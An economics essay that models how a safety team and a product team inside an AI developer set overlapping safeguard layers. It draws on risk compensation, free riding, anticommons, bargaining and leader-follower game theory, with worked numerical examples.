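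In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman compared the actual death rate on the roads with an estimate of what it would have been without car safety rules, and found that the rules had not reduced it. He concluded that protected drivers had driven less carefully, so although crashes were more survivable for people in cars, there were more crashes and more pedestrians died. This corresponds to the borderline case in the two-team model, where the product team's response exactly cancels the safety team's improvement.

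Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, rejected Peltzman's assumptions, model and data, and concluded that the safety standards did reduce deaths. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some offsetting behaviour, but the engineering benefits of the safety devices appeared to be much larger.

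In a later interview, Chicago Booth Review's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman called the 1975 study "a primitive piece of work" but stood by the idea behind it. He said critics accept the basic theory and argue only about the size of the response. That is a fair description of Crandall and Graham but not of Robertson, who also found no empirical support for the theory of driver behavior.

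Seat belts protect the people wearing them, so if belts also make drivers careless, the clearest sign should be more deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. In a later study, *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, Cohen and Einav looked for this sign in data from every US state for 1983 to 1997, when nearly all of them adopted seat belt laws. Greater belt use clearly reduced deaths among people in cars but had no statistically significant effect on deaths among people outside them.

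Cohen and Einav could also explain why some earlier researchers had found the opposite. People are more likely to buckle up when the roads are dangerous, so belt use and deaths can rise together even if belts make nobody careless. Once Cohen and Einav allowed for this, the apparent harm to people outside cars became statistically insignificant. Their result does not rule out that belts make drivers slightly less careful, because only about 5,000 people a year died outside cars, compared with 35,000 inside them, and a modest change in the smaller number is hard to detect.

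The COVID-19 pandemic prompted the same worry about face masks, namely that people who wore them would stop keeping their distance. Millest, Saeed and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of face-covering use on adherence to other COVID-19 protective behaviours*, reviewed 47 papers and found no consistent evidence either way. In 10 of 13 laboratory experiments, people kept less distance from someone in a mask, but in five of six field experiments, masks either made no significant difference or were associated with greater distance.

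So people do not normally offset better protection in full, and a response seen in a laboratory may not occur in ordinary life. A product team may respond more strongly than a driver would, though this is a guess. A driver may take years to notice that cars have become safer, while a product team that tracks its refusal rate could see within days that it is turning away customers more often, and could deliberately change a threshold. Its members also face no personal danger if they loosen the threshold too far.

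### When risk compensation is large

The economist Philip Trammell has used a simple model to work out when risk compensation should be small and when it should be more than complete. An AI developer chooses *C*, which stands for how capable its system is and how widely it deploys it. Other people have already done an amount *S* of safety work. The probability of avoiding a catastrophe is e^(−C/S), so it falls as the developer pushes further and rises with safety work. If there is a catastrophe, the developer gets nothing. If there isn't, it gets C + k, where *k* is the value of carrying on without the new system. The developer's expected payoff is

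e^(−C/S) × (C + k).

This is highest when *C* = *S* − *k*, or when *C* = 0 if *S* is smaller than *k*. Once *S* reaches *k*, each extra unit of safety work therefore leads the developer to push one unit further.

If *k* is zero, the developer sets *C* equal to *S*, and the probability of avoiding catastrophe stays at e^(−1), or about 37%, no matter how much safety work anyone does.

If *k* is positive, meaning that life without the system is better than a catastrophe, safety work increases the risk of catastrophe. If *S* is at most *k*, the developer deploys nothing, so there is no risk. When *S* is twice *k*, the developer deploys, and the chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 61%. When *S* is four times *k*, that chance falls to 47%.

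Aviation has a similarly counterintuitive history. If airplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, almost nobody would fly and fewer people would die in crashes. Early safety work made flying common enough for crashes to become a problem. Later safety work greatly reduced the risk of each flight, and airlines did not offset all of that reduction by flying recklessly, because they had little to gain from doing so.

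In the model, the developer can always gain by raising *C*. Trammell regards this as unrealistic and adds a ceiling. Once the developer reaches it, further safety work reduces risk because the developer can't offset that work by raising *C* any further. Risk compensation should therefore be large when safety concerns hold people back a long way from what they would otherwise do. Trammell uses this to explain why the evidence for risk compensation seems especially strong in NASCAR stock-car racing, where driving slightly faster can noticeably raise a driver's chance of winning. There is less to gain in ordinary driving, and less still in commercial flying.

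The two-team model leads to the same conclusion in a different way. A product team with no concern about harm would set *p* to zero, so *p* measures the team's restraint. Tightening the safety layer backfires only when *p* is above one half.

Trammell expects compensation to be partial in most cases, partly because measured safety improvements usually have some of their intended effect. People also take time to respond, and risk is lower until they do. But a researcher who looks for the response too early will find none.

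One objection from readers of the analysis was that AI developers were not holding back much, and perhaps never would. If developers are already going at nearly full speed, they have little room to speed up in response to safety work, so that work simply helps. Trammell largely agreed about the present, but thought this could well change once AI systems offered enormous benefits along with large risks.

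The objection concerns catastrophic risk from AI as a whole and is weaker for a single product. Fable 5's biology filter at launch shows how much room a company can have to loosen a safeguard.

The same critic pointed out that much safety research helps people agree on how dangerous systems are, as well as making them safer. If developers are holding back, the greatest risk may come from whichever one is least worried, and shared evidence makes such an outlier less likely. On this view, some safety work reduces risk even when compensation is strong. Trammell welcomed the point, and had already suggested that testing models for dangerous abilities might not set off the same response.

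Another reader suspected that developers and safety researchers mostly disagree about the facts rather than want different things. Trammell thought they do both. If the two groups disagree only about how large the risk is, and by a constant proportion, the logic of compensation stays much the same. It changes if they disagree about how much additional safety work helps. The same could be true of a product team and a safety team that want similar things but have looked at different data.

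### Competing labs that must spend more on safety

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, November 2026) quantifies a related response using a more elaborate model. In it, three rival AI labs each decide what share of their computing power to spend on making their AI systems more capable. A lab that gets ahead is more likely to win a commercial prize, but faster development also raises the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy the value of all three labs.

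In the baseline, each lab spends 50% of its computing power on capability research, 5% on safety research, and the rest on serving customers. The probability of catastrophe is 75%. Gan took that figure from a published scenario and does not present it as an estimate, so the changes in the results are more informative than their absolute values.

Gan then requires every lab to spend more on safety, leaving each free to choose how fast it develops.

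| Required safety share | Capability research the labs choose | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50.0% | 75.0% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 67.5% |
| 25% | 75.0% | 53.6% |

In the model, more safety research leads labs to race faster, which offsets some of the reduction in risk but not all of it. A lab slows down only if avoiding the danger is worth more to it than the lead it gives up. With more safety research, waiting another month avoids less danger, while the prize for being ahead stays just as large.

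In the last row, the labs have no computing power left for customers, so they could not have sped up any further. This result is odd for a commercial company, and it arises because Gan leaves the revenue from serving customers out of the labs' payoffs, which makes speed look cheaper than it is.

A second experiment separates the direct benefit of safety work from the labs' response to it. Gan makes safety research 25% more productive and leaves the amount of it unchanged. If the labs kept their original speed, the risk would fall from 75% to 63%. Instead they raise capability research from 50% to 61% of their computing power, and the risk falls only to 66%. Across the productivity increases Gan tried, the faster race cancelled between 26% and 34% of the reduction in risk.

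Gan applies these results to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but does not limit how fast they develop. Gan concludes that it could lower the risk but would not slow the race.

All of this concerns rival labs, not teams within one company. Gan's labs speed up because each can take the prize from the others and no one has authority over all three. A safety team and a product team share an employer that loses if harm gets through and can overrule either team. The product team in the b = 0.4 example also offsets a third of the improvement, but the similarity to Gan's range is a coincidence of the numbers chosen.

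## What happens when both teams decide at the same time

So far the safety team has kept its setting fixed while the product team responded. Suppose instead that each team can change its setting at any time. Economists call these decisions simultaneous, even if the teams act at different moments, because neither team can commit to a setting before the other chooses.

If the safety team weighs harm at *a* = 0.8 and the product team weighs it at *b* = 0.4, the safety team's best response is s = 0.8(1−p) and the product team's is p = 0.4(1−s).

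### How the teams settle

Both layers start at zero. In each round, the safety team chooses its best setting and then the product team responds.

| Round | Safety team's setting (s) | Product team's setting (p) | Residual harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.080 | 0.184 |
| 2 | 0.736 | 0.106 | 0.236 |
| 3 | 0.716 | 0.114 | 0.252 |
| 4 | 0.709 | 0.116 | 0.257 |
| Limit | 0.706 | 0.118 | 0.260 |

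The safety team starts out very strict because nobody else is stopping anything. Once the product team adds a little protection, the safety team can relax slightly, which gives the product team a reason to tighten slightly, and so on. Each round closes about two thirds of the remaining gap between the teams' current levels of strictness and the levels where they eventually settle.

To find the limit directly, put the product team's best response into the safety team's:

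s = 0.8(1 − 0.4(1−s)) = 0.48 + 0.32s.

This gives s = 0.48/0.68 = 0.706. The product team's setting is 0.4 × 0.294 = 0.118, and residual harm is 0.294 × 0.882 = 0.260. The teams reach these settings wherever they start, because this is the only pair in which each team's setting is the best response to the other's.

That point is the simultaneous-move equilibrium, because neither team can lower its costs by changing its setting alone. The safety team's costs are 0.4567, and they would rise to 0.4583 if it loosened to 0.65 or to 0.4577 if it tightened to 0.75. The product team's costs are 0.1107, and they would rise to 0.1176 if it switched its layer off or to 0.1141 if it tightened to 0.2.

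### What a single decision-maker would choose

Now suppose one executive sets both layers. The executive weighs harm at 0.8, as the safety team does, but also counts the burden of strictness on both teams. The company's loss is

0.8(1−s)(1−p) + s²/2 + p²/2.

The company's loss is lowest when s = 0.8(1−p) and p = 0.8(1−s), so both settings are 0.8/1.8, or 0.444. At this *joint optimum*, residual harm is 0.309 and the loss is also 0.444. At the simultaneous-move equilibrium, the loss is 0.464.

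The uncoordinated company therefore lets through less harm but is still worse off. Its lower harm is worth 0.039 to the executive, but the burden of strictness is 0.059 higher. Nearly all of that burden comes from the safety layer, which the safety team has made so strict that each further step adds a lot of burden. The product layer is so loose that tightening it would add very little.

If the company set both layers at 0.491, residual harm would still be 0.260, but the burden would fall from 0.256 to 0.241. This reduction is the clearest sign that the uncoordinated outcome is wasteful, because it is an improvement no matter how much anyone cares about harm.

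The joint optimum may not be better for people outside the company. An outsider who gave harm a weight of more than about 1.19, which is one and a half times the executive's weight, would prefer the uncoordinated outcome to the executive's choice. People who think AI companies underrate the harm they cause may therefore have good reason to worry when a company coordinates its teams more closely.

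Only the product team chooses differently from what the executive would want. With the safety layer at 0.706, the executive would set the product layer at 0.235, twice as strict as the product team's 0.118. The safety team is not too strict given the product team's choice, since with the product layer at 0.118 the executive would also set the safety layer at 0.706.

### Too little protection

The product team stops early because it ignores part of the benefit of its own work. Economists call this *free riding*, meaning that people contribute too little to something they share because they also benefit from others' contributions. *System Reliability and Free Riding*, by the economist Varian, studies it in computer systems whose reliability depends on several people's effort.

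In one of Varian's cases, reliability depends on the sum of everyone's efforts, like the strength of a city wall that several builders work on. Independent safeguard layers fit this case quite well because their miss rates multiply, so the logarithms of those rates add. If each further unit of effort costs the same as the last, the person with the most to gain relative to cost does all the work. The total effort is always too low, and the person doing the work may not be the one who could do it at the lowest cost. The two-team model is less extreme only because the first steps toward strictness cost almost nothing, so the product team still does a little.

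Free riding is easiest to see when the teams are alike. Suppose a company loses 0.8 from harm and each team bears half of that loss, so *a* and *b* are both 0.4. Each team sets its layer at 0.286, which leaves residual harm of 0.510. The joint optimum is still 0.444 for each layer, so both layers are too loose. Coordination would make the system much safer by cutting residual harm to 0.309.

Adding teams does not prevent free riding. In Varian's model, identical people make the same total effort however many of them there are, although the ideal total rises with their number. Cheng (2005) shows in *Redundancy and Reliability* that free riding can even make a system with more redundancy less reliable.

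When layers guard different routes, such as a chat app protected by one team and a programming interface protected by another, an attacker can choose whichever is easier to get through. Varian calls this the *weakest link* case. A team gains nothing by being stricter than the other, but it can't rely on the other's protection either. Reliability then depends on the team with the least to gain relative to the resources it must spend on protection.

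Varian's remedy for free riding in the wall case is a fine: if the system fails, the person who could have prevented failure most cheaply pays for everyone else's losses as well as their own. A company could do something similar by making the product team's performance targets depend on the full cost of incidents. In the two-team example with *a* = 0.8, this would mean raising *b* from 0.4 to 0.8. The teams would then choose 0.444 each, the joint optimum, without negotiating. Residual harm would rise from 0.260 to 0.309 even though the product team would care more about harm. This is because the safety layer's miss rate would nearly double, from 0.294 to 0.556, while the product layer's would fall by just over a third, from 0.882 to 0.556.

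### Too many refusals

Teams can also refuse too much when they decide separately. In *Symmetric Tragedies*, Buchanan and Yoon (2000) explain why with the example of a parking lot where drivers need both a green permit and a red one, each sold by a different seller.

Suppose 120 drivers would park if it were free, and each dollar added to the price deters 10 of them. A single owner would charge $6, fill 60 spaces and earn $360. If drivers must instead pay two sellers who set their prices separately, each seller charges $4. Drivers then pay $8 in total, only 40 of them park, and the sellers earn a combined $320. With five sellers, only 20 drivers would park and the sellers' combined earnings would fall to $200.

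A seller who raises the price of green permits takes into account the drivers this will lose, but not the red permits those drivers would have bought from the other seller. Buchanan and Yoon call this an *anticommons*, where a resource is underused because too many people can shut others out. It is the reverse of the tragedy of the commons, where a resource is overused because too many people can use it. In *Duality in Property*, Parisi, Schulz and Depoorter prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, the same result holds whenever one owner's permission makes the other's more valuable.

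As in Buchanan and Yoon's model of officials who issue permits, each safeguard team can overlook a loss that depends on what both teams do. The comparison is limited, because safeguard teams don't sell permits, and Buchanan and Yoon say their model captures only part of how those officials behave.

For example, suppose each customer makes 20 legitimate requests a month and leaves after two refusals. A single layer that wrongly refuses 2% of requests would drive away about 6% of customers each month. Two such layers that err independently would drive away 18.7%. Each team could test its own layer, find a loss of 6%, and reasonably consider it acceptable. But about a third of the actual loss comes from customers whom each layer refused once, and neither team would find them by testing only its own layer.

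The basic two-team model assumes that each team's burden depends only on its own strictness, so it leaves out the possibility that refusals by one layer make refusals by the other more damaging. If they do, the company has a further reason to loosen at least one layer.

Too little protection and too many refusals can easily occur together. A product team might skip an easy check on suspicious accounts because the safety team's filter catches most of what those accounts send. The safety team might then widen its filter to compensate, refusing many harmless requests. Telling both teams to be stricter would increase refusals, while telling both to be more lenient would let through more harm. The company would do better to add the account check and narrow the filter, which requires deciding on both layers together.

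### Whether the teams can bargain

Two teams with the same chief executive can avoid these outcomes by meeting and agreeing on both settings. Buchanan and Yoon accept that such deals would solve the problem they describe, but simply assume that something makes them impractical. That assumption is less plausible for colleagues than for strangers who own parts of the same parking lot.

Bargaining should work well in the example where each team feels half of the company's loss. Moving from 0.286 to the joint optimum cuts each team's costs from 0.245 to 0.222, so the teams only need to agree. However, each would then be tempted to loosen its layer again.

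The example with unequal weights is much harder. The table compares three outcomes. The company's loss is less than the sum of the two teams' losses because the company counts the harm only once.

| Outcome | s | p | Residual harm | Safety team's costs | Product team's costs | Company's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 0.706 | 0.118 | 0.260 | 0.457 | 0.111 | 0.464 |
| Best deal that leaves neither team worse off | 0.717 | 0.200 | 0.226 | 0.438 | 0.111 | 0.458 |
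| Joint optimum | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.309 | 0.346 | 0.222 | 0.444 |

The product team would refuse the joint optimum because it would double the team's costs. The team would also refuse any other deal that loosened the safety layer, since it benefits from that layer and bears none of the burden. The only deals both teams would accept make both layers stricter. The best of these achieves less than a third of the company's possible gain and moves the safety layer further from the joint optimum.

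The safety team wouldn't gain enough from moving to the joint optimum to compensate the product team, whether with engineers or support for a launch. The move makes the safety team better off by 0.1111 and the product team worse off by 0.1115. The joint optimum allows more harm, which both teams want to avoid. Their weights on harm add up to 1.2, while the executive's is 0.8. Bargaining can be expected to reach the company's optimum only if the teams' weights add up to the company's and the teams can compensate each other for losses. Otherwise, someone with authority over both teams has to impose it.

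Buchanan and Yoon warn that a "genuine zealot" may not respond to compensation. A safety researcher who believes that a loose filter could help someone build a biological weapon would probably refuse extra engineers as compensation for it, and might be right to refuse.

A bargain can also work less well when it comes after the investment. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models a company that supplies an AI model to several competing businesses. The supplier decides how much to invest in safety before negotiating what the businesses will pay. It may invest too little, because the price doesn't fully compensate it for the benefits its investment creates. Tsoy considers separate companies and leaves out catastrophic risks, but a safety team could face the same problem if it spends months making its filter more accurate and only then negotiates over who may use the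 refusals it has saved.

### Bargaining over a safety budget

Alternatively, the company can decide how much it will sacrifice for safety and let people who care about safety decide how to use it. The nonprofit Redwood Research studies risks from advanced AI. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* (2026), by Buck Shlegeris, calls this sacrifice the developer's *safety budget*, which includes money, delays and anything else that makes the AI less useful. People concerned about safety can try to enlarge the budget or develop techniques that provide more safety for the same sacrifice.

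Shlegeris describes two kinds of developer that this picture can fit. The first shares the concerned person's beliefs and values but is in a hurry, perhaps because a less careful rival is a year behind. The two have nothing to bargain over, because the developer already wants the safest measures it can manage. The second cares much less about the risks, but concerned people have some influence over it.

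Shlegeris thinks direct negotiation is the cleanest approach with a developer of the second kind. Employees might threaten to quit, for instance. Ideally, the developer agrees to changes up to some total cost and lets the employees choose them. They will choose the changes they think will improve safety most, and because they work there, they can check whether the company keeps its word.

This arrangement would work in the two-team example. Suppose the executive lets the safety team set both layers, as long as the total burden stays within 0.198. The safety team would set each layer to 0.444, because that stops the most harm within the limit. The executive gets the joint optimum without working out the settings, but has to choose the right limit. If the limit were instead 0.256, the burden the company bears with no agreement, the safety team could cut residual harm from 0.260 to about 0.244.

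The safety team must be free to spend the budget on either layer, though. If it could change only its own layer, it would spend the whole budget there. With a budget of 0.198, it would set its layer to 0.629, the product team would respond by setting its own to 0.149, and residual harm would be 0.316, slightly more than at the joint optimum.

Shlegeris thinks much of the pressure on AI companies will come in other ways, and that the budget model fits these poorly. A company trying to quiet its employees will choose whatever calms them at the least cost, which may do little for safety if the employees haven't thought hard about the risks. Outside assessors have to focus on points they can justify to their audience. Lawmakers must choose measures in advance, partly based on how easy they are to verify, and companies may lobby to change the rules.

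Suppose a company will accept one more false refusal per hundred requests. It could use this allowance for a filter that stops 30% of the remaining harm, or for a more visible one that stops 10%. A safety team with a free choice would take the first. An executive who mainly wants to satisfy an outside assessor might take the second, if it is easier to explain. Allowing more false refusals would then improve safety less than calculated. In such cases, Shlegeris suggests judging a measure partly by how feasible it is to get the company to adopt it, which depends on more than its downsides.

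Shlegeris writes about concerned people and a developer as a whole, so applying the argument to two teams extends it. The argument probably fits best when the product team accepts the safety team's judgment about danger and the two disagree only about how much to give up. If the product team thinks the safety team is wrong about which requests are dangerous, it is likely to resist the safety team's choices as well as how much it has to give up.

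### Merging the teams or keeping them separate

The most direct solution is to put both layers under one manager. A manager who shared the company's goals and knew everything the teams know would choose the joint optimum. Economists have mostly studied managers who know less than that.

*Organization Design for Complex Worlds* (Libgober, 2026) models a headquarters with limited attention for two divisions. If keeping the divisions separate saves no attention, merging them is never worse. Merging is better if the same events affect both divisions and headquarters follows those events, because what it learns about one division then helps it understand the other. For example, a new way of tricking a model could easily affect both a filter and refusal training, and a merged team would have to investigate it only once. If the divisions face unrelated problems, merging saves no attention. Separation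 can be better if each division is easier to follow on its own.

In Libgober's model, nobody has a reason to mislead headquarters. *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* (Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek, 2008) studies managers who do have a reason, because each knows the conditions in their own division best and favors its profits. If headquarters makes the decisions, the managers expect it to impose a compromise, so they exaggerate. A safety team might ask for a wider margin than it needs, and a product team might overstate how many customers a filter drives away.

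Alonso and colleagues find that leaving decisions with the divisions can be better than central control even when coordination is extremely important, provided the managers' interests are similar enough. Under central control, as coordination becomes more important, headquarters pays less attention to each division's particular conditions, and the managers exaggerate more. When managers make their own decisions, a greater need for coordination instead makes them more willing to listen to each other, since a failure to coordinate would hurt them both.

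General Motors had some success with this approach. In 1923 its president, Alfred Sloan, set up a committee where engineers from different divisions could exchange ideas and settle differences. It had no authority over the divisions, and Sloan later compared it to a seminar.

A company could also put one of the teams in charge of both layers. In an earlier version of the paper, Matouschek, Alonso and Dessein (2008) found that putting one division in charge is best when it has more private information than the others, its managers aren't strongly biased toward it, and coordination matters enough. An independent headquarters is better when the managers are strongly biased and the need for coordination is great. A safety team may well know more than a product team about new attacks, but if the company judges the safety team only on incidents, that team will probably give too little weight to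 refusals.

Executives can also let the teams choose the settings and intervene only when the teams can't agree. Alonso and colleagues cite earlier work by Robert Gertner, who modeled an impartial headquarters that steps in only if bargaining between divisions breaks down. Gertner found that having such an arbitrator may encourage the divisions to share information. In the two-team example, however, a dispute might not arise for a long time, because the product team is content with its loose layer and the safety team can compensate by tightening its own.

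## What changes when one team commits first

A company can have one team set its layer first and the other respond, instead of letting both adjust freely or asking them to bargain. Going first matters only if the other team can see the leading team's choice and the leading team can't easily reverse it. If so, the leading team can choose its setting with the other team's reaction in mind, as Ana did with the radiator.

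The weights on harm stay at *a* = 0.8 for the safety team and *b* = 0.4 for the product team.

### When the safety team leads

The product team still responds with p = 0.4(1−s). The safety team can work this out in advance and put it into its own costs, which become

0.8[(1−s) − 0.4(1−s)²] + s²/2.

If the safety team tightens slightly, the first part falls by 0.16 + 0.64*s* for each unit of extra strictness, and the second part rises by *s*. These rates are equal when *s* = 0.16/0.36, or 0.444. The product team then sets *p* = 0.222, and residual harm is 0.556 × 0.778 = 0.432.

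Residual harm was 0.260 when the teams decided at the same time. Letting the safety team go first raises it by two thirds, and the safety team knowingly chooses this outcome.

When both teams choose simultaneously, the safety team takes the product layer's miss rate of 0.882 as fixed, so each unit of extra strictness appears to stop 0.882 units of harm. When the safety team commits first, it knows that the product team will loosen in response to extra strictness, so each unit actually stops only 0.765 units of harm. The last few increases up to 0.706, the safety team's strictness in the simultaneous case, are then no longer worth their burden. The safety team loosens and leaves some of the work to the product team, which tightens from 0.118 to 0.222.

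The safety team gains very little from this. Its costs fall from 0.457 to 0.444, because its burden drops by 0.150 but the extra harm adds 0.138. The product team's costs rise from 0.111 to 0.198.

The same thing happens for other weights. As long as *b* is below one half, the safety layer's miss rate is (1−*a*)/(1−*ab*) when the teams decide at the same time and (1−*a*)/(1−2*ab*) when the safety team commits first. The second rate is higher unless one of the teams puts no weight on harm or *a* is 1. If *b* is above one half, a safety team that commits first turns its layer off.

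That last result is hard to take literally, since no safety team would switch off a filter for biological weapons to influence another team. The model treats all harm as one average quantity and assumes the layer's only purpose is to reduce it. In a milder version that is easier to believe, a safety team puts off an unpopular change because it expects the product team to deal with the problem.

### When the product team leads

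If the product team sets its layer first, the safety team responds with s = 0.8(1−p). This is the backfire case from earlier with the teams reversed. A little work by the product team would raise harm, and the work needed to bring harm below its starting level would be far too burdensome.

The product team therefore sets *p* to zero, the safety team sets *s* to 0.8, and residual harm is 0.200.

| Timing | s | p | Residual harm | Safety team's costs | Product team's costs | Company's loss |
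|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both at the same time | 0.706 | 0.118 | 0.260 | 0.457 | 0.111 | 0.464 |
| Safety team leads | 0.444 | 0.222 | 0.432 | 0.444 | 0.198 | 0.469 |
| Product team leads | 0.800 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.480 | 0.080 | 0.480 |
| Joint optimum | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.309 | 0.346 | 0.222 | 0.444 |

Of the three timings, harm is lowest when the team that cares less about harm commits first and does nothing. But this timing is also the worst for the company by the executive's measure, because the safety layer has to do all the safeguarding.

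Each team does best when it commits first and worst when it follows, so both could be tempted to announce a loose setting early. If each committed expecting the other to follow, the safety team would choose 0.444 and the product team zero. Residual harm would then be 0.556, more than twice its level when the teams decide simultaneously.

### Varian's result on sequential contributions

In a 1994 article on sequential contributions to public goods, Varian compared people who take turns paying toward a shared good with people who pay at the same time. He found that the total is never larger when they take turns, and is sometimes smaller, because the first person can give little and leave the next to make up the difference.

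The outcome fits Varian's result when the safety team leads, but not when the product team leads, because protection then goes up. In Varian's setting, contributions add together, and the follower at most makes up for what the leader holds back. In the two-team model, the miss rates multiply, and a follower that already stops more than half of harmful requests more than makes up for what the leader holds back.

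Varian also found that, with a simple form of preferences, the person who values the shared good least would pay most for the right to go first. The two teams fit that pattern, since leading rather than following lowers the product team's costs by 0.118 and the safety team's by only 0.036. If the teams traded favors for the right to go first, the product team would probably get it.

### Which layer the executive should fix

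An executive can move before either team by fixing one layer and letting the other team respond. In this example, fixing the safety layer barely reduces the company's loss. At the best setting, 0.615, the product team responds with 0.154 and the loss is 0.462, compared with 0.464 with no intervention.

Fixing the product layer works far better. If the executive sets it to 0.444 and leaves the safety team free to choose, the safety team also chooses 0.444, which is the joint optimum. It does so because it weighs harm exactly as the executive does. If it gave harm more weight, the two settings would no longer match the optimum exactly.

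### When one team detects and the other enforces

In the cases so far, either layer can stop a request alone, but other safeguards work only as a pair. Suppose the safety team runs a monitor that flags accounts, and the product team controls the system that suspends them. Flagging an account stops nothing unless someone acts on the flag. OpenAI's monitor for Astra has this problem with requests it can flag but can't automatically pause.

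If the safety team detects a share *s* of misuse and the product team acts on a share *p* of what the safety team detects, the share caught is *sp*. The safety team's costs are

0.8(1−sp) + (s−0.2)²/2,

and the product team's are

0.4(1−sp) + (p−0.2)²/2.

The burden is now smallest at an effort of 0.2 instead of zero, assuming each team would do some of this work anyway, perhaps to deal with spam. Without that starting effort, both teams would end up doing nothing, because neither has a reason to act if the other doesn't.

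A unit of extra detection benefits the safety team by 0.8p and adds s − 0.2 to its burden, so its best response is s = 0.2 + 0.8p. By the same reasoning, the product team's best response is p = 0.2 + 0.4s. Each team's best response rises with the other team's setting, so the layers are strategic complements.

If the teams decide at the same time, substituting one team's response into the other's gives s = 0.36 + 0.32s, so s = 0.529 and p = 0.412. The teams then catch 21.8% of misuse.

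If the safety team commits first, it knows that the product team will act on a share 0.2 + 0.4s of the safety team's detections, so the share caught will be s(0.2 + 0.4s). Another unit of detection is worth 0.16 + 0.64s to the safety team, and the burden it adds is still s − 0.2. The benefit is larger at every setting below 1, so the safety team detects everything it can (s = 1). The product team then acts on 0.6 of those detections, and together they catch 0.600.

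| Timing | s | p | Share caught | Safety team's costs | Product team's costs | Company's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both at the same time | 0.529 | 0.412 | 0.218 | 0.680 | 0.335 | 0.702 |
| Safety team leads | 1.000 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.640 | 0.240 | 0.720 |
| Product team leads | 0.822 | 0.778 | 0.640 | 0.482 | 0.311 | 0.649 |
| Joint optimum | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.320 | 0.320 | 0.640 |

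With two blocking layers, having the safety team commit first raised harm by two thirds. Here it cuts uncaught misuse from 0.782 to 0.400. In both cases the safety team wants the product team to do more. It achieves this by holding back when the layers are substitutes, as the two blocking layers are, and by working harder when they are complements, as they are here.

Both teams do better when either one commits first than when they choose simultaneously, but each would rather follow than lead. The safety team's cost, for example, is 0.640 if it leads and 0.482 if it follows. The teams could easily wait for each other and end up with the simultaneous outcome anyway. A manager would help both by telling one of them to go first.

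The executive should still be careful about which team commits first. When the safety team does, the company's loss is slightly higher than when both teams decide at the same time, because the safety layer runs at its most burdensome setting while the product team ignores 40% of what that layer finds. Having the product team commit first lowers the company's loss and also catches slightly more.

### Models of teams inside an AI developer

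Nobody appears to have published a game-theoretic model of two teams inside one AI developer. Researchers who apply leader-follower games to AI usually treat the developer as a single player.

*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) describes an AI lab that commits first to a policy for releasing a model that helps both attackers and defenders of software. An attacker and a defender then race over a set of newly disclosed vulnerabilities, with the attacker working through the steps needed to exploit each one and the defender through the steps needed to patch it. The lab anticipates the outcome of this race and chooses the release policy that maximizes the defender's welfare minus the opportunity cost of delay. A safety team and a product team could disagree about how to weigh those two terms, but the paper treats the lab as a single decision-maker that has already settled the weighting.

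*Ten people on the inside*, one informal account of disagreement within a developer, comes from Redwood Research. It describes a hypothetical small group of safety-minded staff at a company that cares less about the risks. They have little political capital and perhaps 3% of the company's computing power. They can use complicated methods within their own team, but anything they introduce elsewhere must require few resources and be very easy to comply with, because the company will roll back anything that makes someone else's work harder.

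A team whose colleagues can undo its strict setting can move first but can't commit, because they don't have to treat that setting as fixed when they choose their own. Neither account gives payoffs or an equilibrium, so neither can show how much protection would result.

### A model maker followed by a specialist

The closest formal analysis concerns two companies rather than two teams in one company. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) study a company that builds a general-purpose AI model and a specialist company that adapts it for a particular field, such as medicine. The model maker invests in safety first, and the specialist then adds to it.

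In the simplest version, the model maker raises safety to *g* at a cost of g², and the specialist adds *d* at a cost of d². The finished product earns revenue of g + d. The companies agree in advance how to share it, and the figures below assume an equal split. Each company receives half of the revenue its own work brings in, so it stops investing once it has added 0.25 to safety, which makes final safety 0.5.

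Now a regulator requires the specialist to deliver a product with safety of at least 0.49, which the product already exceeds. Before the rule, if the model maker had invested nothing, the specialist would still have added only 0.25, and the product would have ended up at 0.25. Under the rule, the specialist has to bring the product up to 0.49 whatever the model maker does. The model maker can therefore stop investing, which saves it 0.0625 in costs and loses it only 0.005 in revenue, and final safety falls to 0.49.

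With an equal split, every floor between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety in this way. A floor just above 0.375 reduces safety by a quarter. Below 0.375, the model maker would lose too much revenue by withdrawing, so it carries on as before. A floor above 0.5 can't lower safety, because compliance alone raises the product above its old safety level.

Laufer and colleagues prove that whenever both companies get a share of the revenue, some weak floor backfires. The range of floors that backfire is wider when the model maker's share is larger. In *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* (Fast Company Middle East), Laufer compares the effect to a law that requires restaurants to inspect every ingredient but requires nothing of their suppliers, who could then relax their own checks.

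The outcome is very different if the regulator also sets a floor for the model maker. The table shows the results with an equal split.

| Rule | Model maker's investment | Specialist's addition | Final safety | Model maker's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Model maker must reach 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
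| Specialist must reach 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| Model maker must reach 0.5, specialist 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

In the last row, safety doubles and both companies earn more than they did with no rules. They couldn't have reached this outcome by promising each other to invest 0.5. Once the model maker had invested, the specialist could add only 0.25 and earn 0.313 instead of 0.250. The model maker would be left with 0.125, less than if it had never made the deal. It can foresee this, so it doesn't invest. The floors stop the specialist from going back on its word, which is why Laufer and colleagues call them a commitment device.

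A strict floor on the specialist alone also raises safety to 1, but it leaves the specialist with no profit and so no reason to stay in the market. The model maker does just enough to keep the specialist from leaving.

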